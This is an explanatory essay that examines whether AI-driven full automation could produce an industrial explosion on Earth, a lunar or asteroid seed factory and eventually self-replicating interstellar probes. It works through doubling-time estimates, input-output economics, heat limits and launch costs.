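# From Automated Industry to the First Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes

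## The scenario and the ideas behind it

A self-replicating interstellar probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, stops there, and uses the material it finds to build industry and more probes. Nobody has come close to building one. Scientists have discussed the idea since the 1970s, mostly to ask why we see no alien probes if such machines could fill the galaxy. Since 2025, several AI researchers have discussed how humans might launch their own. They argue that once AI can do all physical and mental work, factories could build more factories without waiting for workers, industry could grow many times faster than it ever has, and the first probes could leave soon afterwards. Whoever launched them might then keep a lead in claiming distant star systems.

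### Six conditions

That story depends on six things, and all of them have to hold.

1. Full automation. AI and machines can do every physical and mental task needed to run and expand industry.
2. Fast doubling on Earth. The stock of robots, factories and power plants grows to twice its size every year or faster, and goes on doing so many times over. Such growth goes by the name of an industrial explosion.
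3. A foothold in space. A first set of machines, the seed factory, starts work on the Moon, an asteroid or a planet, and a larger industry grows out of it.
4. Enough power. That industry builds solar collectors on a scale far beyond anything on Earth, because fast probes take enormous energy to launch.
5. A working probe. It survives the flight, brakes at another star and copies itself there, with nobody near enough to help.
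6. A lead that lasts. The first actor to launch gets to distant systems ahead of its rivals and keeps what it reaches.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. Robots might learn every trade and still wait years for mines, transformers and building permits. An industry that doubles every year on Earth might stall on the Moon for lack of microchips. Someone might build all the collectors the plan calls for and then find that no probe can survive interstellar dust at the speed it needs. Or everything might work up to the launch, and two years later a rival might send a faster probe that overtakes the first.

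A scenario that depends on a long chain of conditions is less likely than it feels. If a reader gives each of the six conditions here an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 53 percent. These inputs are only illustrative. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes its own plan for sending probes to every reachable galaxy as "a conjunction of designs", but argues that most of the steps have substitutes. If engineers can't make a rocket slender enough to avoid the dust, for example, they can look for a way to shield it. This is a good answer for the engineering, but it does less to support the lasting lead, because a rival can use the same substitutes. It also ignores delay. A twenty-year detour would matter a great deal to someone in a race, even if it wouldn't matter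 to a civilisation with millennia available.

### Machines that copy themselves

The theory behind such probes goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Many people thought machine reproduction was impossible in principle, and Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a common argument for this view. A machine that copies itself would need a description of itself, and because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

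Von Neumann's informal design avoids the regress. In it, a machine floats among spare parts, carrying a memory tape of instructions. Following the tape, it picks up a part, tests whether it is the right one, throws it back if it isn't, and joins the right ones together until it has built a second body with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the offspring on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the machine first follows the instructions on it and then copies them without interpreting them, as a photocopier would. Von Neumann later gave a formal demonstration in a simpler world, a checkerboard on which every square can take one of 29 states.

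In the informal version the parts are supplied, and von Neumann saw that self-replication becomes trivial if they are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. A factory on the Moon has no such supply, so it matters how much of the factory's own parts, by mass, it can make from local material. This share is called closure. A lunar factory with 95 percent closure can import the rest from Earth. At another star there are no deliveries, and a stock of chips brought for the first copy would not supply later ones.

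Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which arrives and does the building, from the probe, which is everything that leaves the launcher, including the braking rocket and fuel. Their model replicator weighs 30 grams, an estimate based on an analogy with seeds and acorns, and they use 500 tonnes as an upper limit. Stopping the 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket requires a probe of about 31 tonnes.

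Researchers in this field give speeds as fractions of *c*, the speed of light, which is roughly 300,000 kilometres a second. Dividing a distance in light-years by this fraction gives the travel time in years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a probe cruising at 0.1*c* takes 42 years to reach it, at 0.5*c* a little over eight, and at 0.99*c* a little over four. Near *c*, kinetic energy increases much faster than speed. A probe at 0.99*c* has about forty times the kinetic energy of an equally heavy one at 0.5*c*, but takes about half as long to make the trip.

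This is why there is interest in a collector swarm, a large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Many writers call it a Dyson swarm, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A swarm that delivers 10²⁰ watts, called a launch-scale swarm here, would supply about one four-millionth of the Sun's output, which is nearly 600 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### What doubling does

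Take 1,000 robots that can build more robots, with a doubling time of one year. After a year there are 2,000, after two years 4,000, after three 8,000. After ten years there are 1,024,000, because ten doublings multiply a stock by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, about a thousandfold. Ten more doublings multiply it by another thousand. So after twenty years the 1,000 robots have become about a billion, and the stock has grown about a millionfold. In general a stock *N*₀ with doubling time *T* grows in time *t* to

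*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Because the stock of robots grows by doubling, starting size matters less than one would think. An actor who begins with a thousand times as many robots is only ten doublings ahead, which is ten years if the stock doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month. Half of the final stock appears in the last doubling period, so the stock is a small fraction of its final size for most of the growth period.

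The same arithmetic shows roughly how much growth a launch-scale swarm would require. Humanity's energy production equals roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), or a little under 2 × 10¹³ watts. Reaching the swarm's 10²⁰ watts means multiplying that by about six million, which takes between 22 and 23 doublings. That would take 22 or 23 years if the doubling time were one year, and less than two years if it were one month.

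The formula is accurate only while *T* stays constant. Bacteria can double in under an hour, but only until they run out of food. Factories might run short of ore, imported parts, cold places to dump waste heat, or sunlit space, so the doubling time for the first ten doublings may not hold for the next ten.

### From a lunar factory to a race for galaxies

People often call these spacecraft von Neumann probes. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, consider the name a mistake because they found no evidence that von Neumann ever thought of sending such a machine to the stars. The earliest scientific proposal they know of came in 1974 from Michael Arbib, who was already uneasy about the idea and asked, "What if they start to mutate?"

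The engineering work began in the summer of 1980, when a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara worked out how a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon might use local rock and established processing methods to grow into a plant able to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the results. In the same year, Freitas (1980) did the calculations for sending a seed factory to another star in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. Freitas started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star. The new probe had to stop at its destination, so a much larger rocket had to carry the whole braking rocket as cargo. The fuelled ship weighs 10.7 million tonnes, for a payload of about 1,000 tonnes. It cruises at 0.12*c*, arrives after some fifty years, and drops a 443-tonne seed onto a moon of a giant planet. The seed grows into a factory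 that builds one new ship every 500 years.

Freitas offered this sketch to show that a self-replicating interstellar probe is plausible. It assumes that the Daedalus design would work and that space and manufacturing technology is about ten times better than in 1980, but it doesn't rely on molecular machinery. It has held up well enough as a lower limit on what machines could do that Armstrong and Sandberg took their 500-tonne ceiling from it. Its timetable is useless for the present question, because a rival that needs 500 years to build the next ship would not worry anyone.

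For a while after that, self-replicating probes were discussed mainly in the debate over whether aliens exist. In 1981 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation could build such probes and that they would be all over the galaxy by now, so their absence is evidence that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman published a rebuttal.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), treats interstellar colonization as a race. It supposes that nobody can enforce property rights in an untouched star system, so the system goes to whoever lands first. Over many generations of colonies, the frontier fills with the descendants of those who travelled fastest, whatever the founders cared about, because everyone else has fallen behind. They put their resources into speed and into replacing losses, to the point where, at the leading edge, on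 average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony.

Hanson's selection effect depends on those many generations. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) points out that a civilisation that sends probes straight to remote galaxies goes through only a few, which gives selection much less opportunity to act. Armstrong and Sandberg had described such a plan five years earlier. They calculated that starting to colonise the whole reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output, gathered by a swarm of collectors built from the planet Mercury. In the later paper, Sandberg considers two groups from the same species trying this at the same time, and finds that the better-supplied group wins if each can see what the other is doing.

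Much of that result depends on the assumption that once a group has claimed a system, nobody takes it away. Sandberg defends this assumption with a scorched-earth threat. A defender who can turn matter into energy can destroy the system's resources before an invader gets them, leaving the invader with nothing to show for the resources spent on the trip. Sandberg grants that the threat only works on invaders who want the resources. It would not deter an invader who simply wants the defender gone.

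Armstrong and Sandberg were arguing about what physics and engineering permit, to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no aliens. A thousand years more or less makes no difference to their argument, and they expect AI and self-replicating machines to become available "over the next few millennia". Their paper is decent evidence that interstellar replication can be done, but not that it can be done by 2050.

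### The link to AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason why the first interstellar probes might come early. They argue that machines have so far needed workers to complement them, so a shortage of people eventually limited what more machines could add. If AI and dexterous robots can replace nearly all skilled labour, that limit disappears. Robots could extract the material, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the power plants and chip factories that keep them running, and output might double every few years or even months. They think expansion into space could follow soon after. A country or company with a temporary technical lead could take resources in the solar system, outgrow everyone else without fighting, and send probes to other stars. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as they suspect, the first division of the stars would then stay fixed. This argument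 takes up a few paragraphs of a long paper on other dangers, and the interstellar part is only briefly sketched.

In July 2026 a version of the same expectation appeared in a policy proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It describes how the American and Chinese governments could hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the advice as "slow everything down". Yet Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that yearly growth under the plan would still reach double and even triple digits. At 100 percent a year, an economy doubles every year. Alexander also shows how a modest difference in growth rates compounds. If the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would gain on the Chinese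 by a factor of 2.5/2 = 1.25 each year. Since 1.25¹⁰ is about 9, if the two economies started out equal, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor.

Space appears only in an epilogue and a supplement because, according to Alexander, the team feared that discussing how to auction galaxies would put off officials in Washington. The epilogue makes shares of the cosmos permanent property. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to this because wealth from before the AI transition would then permanently determine who owns what.

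Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops at length another suggestion from the supplement. Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, wants every departing probe to carry a superintelligent AI whose one narrow job is to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others or doing harm on a galactic scale. The rules have to travel with the probe because distance makes later punishment hopeless; news of a conquered galaxy might take millions of years to reach the neighbours. The harms Forethought has in mind include those listed by Jordan Stone, who describes ways, many of them scientifically uncertain, in which one reckless civilisation could bring down all the others. Forethought also includes Hanson's burnt commons, but says that how much a race would waste is "pretty unclear", because nobody knows how feasible it is to harvest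 most of a star's energy quickly and use it for faster probes.

All of this depends on full automation, which is much further along for mental work than for physical work. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, under human direction. People still do most of the digging, wiring, welding and repair. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse judged that general-purpose robots outside special settings were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but improving fast.

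## How fast automated industry could double on Earth

Factories already make most of what factories consist of, but they can't make workers, so a shortage of people has so far limited what more machines could add. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains this with constant returns to scale, a standard idea in economics. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much, but doubling a factory's size without adding staff yields much less than double the output, so after a point there is little reason to expand it. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment and buildings.

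If robots can do every job, firms can manufacture workers along with everything else. Growth then depends on how quickly the whole stock of machines, including robots, can build a copy of itself. At a minimum, the machines must make robots faster than robots wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this condition as the rate at which robots produce new robots divided by the rate at which they retire. The robot population grows if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

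If a robot lasts five years on average, a population that doubles every year needs about 0.69 new robots per existing robot per year for growth (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2) and another 0.2 to replace retired robots. Each robot therefore has to account for about 4.5 new ones over its five years. This ratio can change as the population grows. If robots become more productive in larger numbers, a population that would die out when small can sustain itself above a critical size. Growth levels off if they interfere with each other.

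### Two rough estimates

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages. At first people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, watching through phones and other sensors and giving advice. Next come fully autonomous robot factories. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, because machines in many factories can do it together. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be the fastest because small things, such as bacteria, copy themselves faster than large ones.

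AI-directed human labour gives a one-time gain in output, which one estimate puts at about 10 times. The estimate multiplies a factor of 2 from making workers more productive, 3 from running every organisation about as well as the best firms, and 2 from people moving from desk jobs to manual work, then rounds down from 12. This looks generous. The first two factors probably overlap, since one reason a firm does well is that it has good workers, and it's hard to see how better direction of workers could get ten times as much steel out of the same furnaces. Even at face value, the gain is worth only a little over three doublings, and any further doublings have to come from robots.

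Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of how fast robots could double at first on American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They print "bn" for both figures, and a table in their appendix has the ratio upside down.) If all of that value went into new factories and equipment, the sector would produce a second stock of capital in about two years. If each new machine also went to work at once, the stock would compound at 2.6/5.4, or 48 percent a year, and double in about 1.4 years.

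This estimate leaves out the cost of human labour, roughly half the total, but Davidson and Hadshar expect that running factories day and night would more than offset the omission. They also think that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. They therefore estimate that industry could double in a year or less.

They also calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock works three times as many hours, and they assume it is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

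Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, the factory has only about one year to pay for itself, so this part of the robot's cost rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one year. They give this method less weight, which is reasonable, since it also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied.

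Both methods give about a year, and the main text says that the first doubling time is probably "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". Over a decade, a stock grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every year, but only about tenfold if it doubles every three years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

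### Faster with practice

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. If robots cost half as much to make, the same industry can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar therefore ask how many times production has to double before costs halve. In the studies they collect, the number is 3 for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware and similar industries, and 2 to 10 for energy industries. They have no trustworthy figure for robots, but guess that the robot stock will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

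The table shows what this would mean for nine doublings, assuming that the first takes one year and that the speed-up comes in steps. Nine doublings multiply a stock by about 500, which is roughly how much energy use could grow on Earth.

| Doublings needed before the growth rate doubles | Time for nine doublings | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 9 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 7 years | 6 months |
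| 3 | 5.25 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |

The bottom row is implausible because a power station can't be built in an afternoon. With any speed-up of this kind, the formula eventually predicts infinitely many robots on a definite date, so something else must limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. Some bacteria double within hours, but a bacterium may be too simple to lead to complex machines, so Davidson and Hadshar turn to animals with brains. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks under good conditions. Two fruit flies can become 202 adults in eight days, which is roughly one doubling a day. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

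Flies show that something with a brain can multiply this fast, but they show much less about a mine, a smelter and a chip factory. A fly larva grows up surrounded by food containing complicated molecules it can use, so it is closer to von Neumann's machine, surrounded by floating spare parts, than to a factory that starts from rock. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of duckweed, which starts from simple materials and can double in under two days but produces only more duckweed.

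Davidson and Hadshar also check whether growth could become this fast before it reaches Earth's limits. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, and they calculate that Earth could power 10¹⁴. That leaves room for a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings, by the end of which their middle estimate of the doubling time falls to a few hours. But humanoid robots have room for thirty doublings only because there are so few now. The power stations and smelters that support them start from a large base and have room for about nine. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, nine doublings would shorten it to six or seven weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any equipment that improves more slowly than robots could slow overall growth. Power equipment is an obvious candidate, because energy industries may need as many as ten doublings to halve their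 costs.

### What every industry buys from every other

Manufacturing's value added includes goods such as biscuits and medicines, which can't be used to build factories. A better estimate would track whether industry can make the goods needed to build more factories, in the right proportions. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, does this with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity used to make aluminium or the aluminium used to make aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, adds data on each industry's equipment and buildings, and assumes that robots and computers replace the workers.

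The next step is to find the fastest rate at which all these industries can grow together if they reinvest everything. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of four technical posts in which Binder sets out the analysis, gives the mathematics. Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. Some of this output goes into other products (*Ax*), some replaces worn-out capital (*Dx*), and the rest becomes new capital. If *K* records how much capital each unit of output requires, and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

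*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Exactly one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible *g*, the von Neumann growth rate. In an economy that makes only machinery, for example, each tonne of yearly output might require a stock of one tonne and use up 0.3 tonnes as inputs and 0.1 tonnes as replacements. This leaves 0.6 tonnes for expansion, so *g* is 0.6 a year and the stock doubles in 0.69/0.6 years, or about 14 months.

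Binder finds a doubling time of about a year for the real tables, and well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The technical version puts the doubling time between nine months, if machines run every hour of the week, and 1.2 years, if they run at the more realistic pace that factories could sustain in an emergency. Both figures assume that mines will need twice as much equipment as ores get poorer. An economy that reinvested half its output and consumed the rest would double every 20 months.

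Robots and chips make up a small part of this economy, and Binder argues that even a tenfold increase over their expected cost would not significantly affect growth. But in the technical post, with machines running their present hours, that increase lengthens the doubling time from about 1.2 years to just over two. This is a substantial slowdown, though it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* deliberately assumes no new technology. It estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if firms only changed which existing methods they use. Some of the savings come from no longer building offices, and others from returning to older methods. American industry has been replacing workers with machines for seventy years, so it now needs more capital for each unit of output, and the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved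 since 1947. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers and needs little capital can be a better investment than a modern one that employs five.

Fuel limits could slow this growth, because cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold and burning coal on that scale would wreck the climate. If industry switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than one. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a power sector built from present-day solar panels takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, compared with one month for today's mostly fossil-fuelled sector. Flimsy panels designed to last a single year could cut the solar figure to days, but chips, robots and vehicles might still take longer to multiply than the power supply.

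All of these speeds are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has plenty of shops, houses and hospitals but few factories that make machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change from today's economy to the right mix while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Electricity takes longer because it is already a big industry and expanding it requires a lot of capital. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of six months, the first doubling of electricity takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Meanwhile, the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions.

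This slow start is probably the most useful result in the series for estimating dates. It also shows why it is misleading to quote a one-year doubling time as if it applied from the day of full automation.

### What could slow it down

Everything so far assumes machines that can do every job. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which seems fair. Binder does give a reason to expect robots soon after AI can do all remote work. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines with a competent operator can already do skilled physical jobs.

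Robots may still be unable to do a few tasks. Binder replies that the people they replace can do those tasks instead. If one task in twenty still needs a human, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings. Nine doublings without more workers would require the human share to fall below about one part in 500. Binder also assumes that former drivers and accountants can do the remaining work, which might take ten years to learn.

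Construction time has a simple effect on growth. Suppose capital would grow at rate *r* if new factories opened instantly, but in fact they open after a delay *L*. The actual rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*).

If an economy would double every year without construction delays, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time to about 16 months, and a two-year delay lengthens it to two years. The effective delay is only about half the building time, because builders commit materials gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. With today's methods, construction time therefore rules out doubling every few weeks, but not every year or two.

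Shortages are a more serious problem, at least at the start. Manufacturers of transformers and turbines have order backlogs of several years. Binder mentions these waits in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* but leaves them out of the calculation, reasoning that they come from full order books and not from the time it takes to build the equipment. This is reasonable for an economy that has had years to build more transformer factories, but the first doubling would have to happen before the backlogs cleared.

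Chips could be a worse bottleneck. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one commenter argued that the most advanced chips might be the main constraint, because a very complex industry with long lead times would have to expand enormously. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital required, but had not investigated in detail and admitted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a weakness of the method, because a table in dollars doesn't show whether a cheap part can be made by anyone or by only one company.

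Governments could also refuse permits. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that refusing would be very costly, and that any country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. Binder makes the same argument about American states. The argument works better against a ban in one place than against slow approvals everywhere. Waiting for a permit ties up little capital, so firms could apply early. But an industry that doubles every year and waits two years for approval has to apply for sites four times the size of everything it owns, and people living nearby might oppose such large applications. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* avoids this problem by assuming that AI removes regulatory delays entirely.

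In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The three researchers see this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, and don't claim the delay is permanent.

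Binder thinks that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, because AI workers would be more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of machine. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* offers some support for quick adoption, saying that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared so far. Most of that spread has been in software, though, where adoption doesn't require physical construction.

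The effect of a delay depends on whether it happens once or with every round of factories. If companies need five years to learn how to run factories without people, the explosion starts five years late and then goes at full speed. If each new round of factories needs another two years of land purchases, hearings and grid connections, those two years limit how short the doubling time can be. The objection from Kapoor and colleagues seems strongest for AI-directed human labour, where existing firms have to change how they treat their staff. It is weaker for a new factory with no staff, though the factory would still need a site and a power line.

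The fastest-growing economy would make machinery, metals and power plants instead of consumer goods, so its owners would also have to prefer building more factories to consuming more. Binder expects competition between companies and between countries to push them that way. This is plausible for rivals in an arms race, but it is an assumption about politics and doesn't follow from the input-output tables.

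Most economists don't expect explosive growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. In *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, the hosts of a podcast describe "practically falling out of our chairs" at a model from the research group Epoch AI whose default scenario had the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that financial markets don't seem to expect explosive growth either.

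These doubts are mostly about whether full automation will happen soon. Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities. According to 80,000 Hours, when Epoch AI added a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 to a standard growth model, output grew by 30 percent a year, doubling about every 2.6 years. That is slower than Binder's estimate but still far faster than anything in economic history. An economist can accept this result and still forecast slow growth if they don't expect such a robot to be built. Binder also measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because machine-made goods would become extremely cheap. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell remarks in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that "real GDP is not a quantity". The number of factories, which is what matters for launching probes, might therefore rise much faster than GDP.

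### Earth's heat limit

About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5 percent of this, or 10¹⁶ watts, which would run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses. They expect energy to run short before raw materials do, because nearly all the energy industry uses becomes heat, and a planet that produced much more energy than it receives from the Sun would become uninhabitable.

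The 5 percent figure is round but sensible. If fusion or fission reactors supplied 10¹⁶ watts, they would release about 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly five times the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solar panels would add less heat, since much of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but there isn't enough land for them to supply that much power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that covering all the land on Earth with panels would yield 6 × 10¹⁵ watts and take more than three times the world's known copper resources.

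Humanity now uses a little under 2 × 10¹³ watts, so reaching 10¹⁶ watts would take about nine doublings. If the whole world followed Binder's figures, with four years for the first doubling, two for the second and one for each of the other seven, it would reach that level 13 years after full automation. If people consumed half of what they produced, it would take about 18 years. With Davidson and Hadshar's speed-up after every three doublings, and no slow start, it would take a little over five. A higher heat limit wouldn't add much time, because going from 5 percent of the sunlight to 20 percent takes only two more doublings. The launch-scale swarm needs 10²⁰ watts, ten thousand times the limit on Earth, so another thirteen doublings or so would have to happen in space.

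## Placing the first factory in space

Space industry would start with whatever rockets could carry, so it would need more than the thirteen doublings between Earth's heat limit and a launch-scale swarm. That count starts from the largest industry Earth can support. A seed factory would have to repeat much of the growth that has already happened on Earth. A heavier seed would need fewer doublings but cost more to launch.

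### What the seed contains

A factory that grows from local material needs power, digging equipment, a way to refine soil into metals and chemicals, machines that turn these into parts, and robots to assemble them. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) list equipment for all of this. They worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center and based some of the equipment's masses on prototypes they had tested in the field.

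| Job | Equipment | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Power station, machine for making solar cells | 2.2 |
| Digging | Five small excavators | 0.4 |
| Refining | Two chemical plants, one metals refinery | 2.6 |
| Making parts | Eight 3D printers | 2.0 |
| Assembly | Three humanoid robots | 0.5 |

The set weighs about 7.7 tonnes, runs on 64 kilowatts and makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour. If it works 70 percent of the time, it makes about 25 tonnes of parts a year, three times its own weight. But it can't copy itself, because it can't make electronics or good alloys.

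NASA's 1980 lunar factory would have started much closer to full replication, without first building a series of cruder factories. Freitas and Merkle say the study group chose a 100-ton seed partly because NASA could plausibly have landed that much. According to Metzger and colleagues, the design included 12 tons of paving robots and 4.4 tons of mining robots. They thought thirty years of progress in robotics had made so much mass unnecessary.

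Freitas and Merkle also describe a calculation that shows the advantage of replication. A 100-ton lunar plant that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years to produce a million tons of them. Six thousand such plants would need one year, and one plant could become six thousand in fewer than 13 doublings. Each plant would make its own weight in solar cells about every seven months. Copying the plant would presumably take longer, since a refinery is harder to make than a solar cell.

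Metzger and colleagues use a lighter seed by letting the technology become cruder at first. The machines from Earth build a second generation out of poor alloys, which makes it 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. They compare this second generation to the machines of the 1700s. Later generations catch up with modern industry, using designs from Earth and imported electronics until the factory can make its own electronics. The model has six generations at two-year intervals, and they allow about 20 years for the whole programme.

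In the fast version, 41 tonnes arrive from Earth in total, and the Moon ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. In the slow version, the factories work at half speed on average, which leaves time for experiments and repairs. Only 12 tonnes then arrive from Earth, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes in the fast version takes about twelve doublings. If new generations do follow every two years, the mass doubles about once a year, close to the estimates for industry on Earth.

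These results are sensitive to small changes because errors compound over six generations. The fast version assumes each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, a single generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in iron or aluminium, which seems sensible because foundries already work this way. If robots took three times as long to assemble each machine, the programme would have to land about 83 tonnes from Earth or run for another six to eight years. Full automation should solve the problem of slow assembly, but it wouldn't by itself make printers or furnaces faster.

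### The Moon or an asteroid

The Moon's main advantage is that it is close. A spacecraft can get there in about three days, and a signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go there and back, so people on Earth could guide the first robots. Trips to near-Earth asteroids usually take months or years. NASA's OSIRIS-REx took a little over two years to reach the asteroid Bennu. When an asteroid is on the far side of the Sun, a signal can take more than half an hour to go there and back. This delay matters less if the robots can run the factory without people, but replacement parts would still have to make the long trip from Earth.

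A factory at an asteroid could get constant sunlight by floating its solar panels in open space. Most places on the Moon are dark for two weeks at a time, though a few high points near the poles get light for much longer. Metzger and colleagues assume that a factory at one of these points could run 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent nearer the equator. In their model, this difference changes the final size of the industry more than tenfold.

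The Moon's gravity, one-sixth of Earth's, keeps soil, tools and molten metal in place, so engineers could adapt familiar methods. But landing and leaving both take fuel. An asteroid has almost no gravity, so shipping products out is easy, but digging is hard because an excavator that pushes on the ground also pushes itself away.

Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium, but carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen are scarce outside the polar ice. Metzger and colleagues think the Moon has every element industry needs, but they want to move industry to the main asteroid belt as soon as possible because the ice will run out. In their plan, six ships carry a 72-tonne seed to the belt, using about 1,400 tonnes of lunar propellant. Some near-Earth asteroids contain water and carbon and others are mostly iron and nickel, so a factory at a single small one might lack something essential.

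The Moon therefore looks like the better place for a first attempt, when parts will break and designers will have overlooked things. Anyone whose robots had already run a factory in space would have less reason to start on the Moon.

### The launch bill

Landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles requires launching about four kilograms into low Earth orbit, because the lander and its fuel have to go up too. Metzger and colleagues used this ratio and a price of $10,000 per kilogram to orbit, which puts the cost of launching a 100-tonne seed at $4 billion and a 12-tonne seed at about $0.5 billion.

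Launch prices have fallen since. According to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cut the average from $18,500 per kilogram to $2,700. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the present cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, which reduces the cost of delivering 100 tonnes to the Moon to $600 million, excluding the lander.

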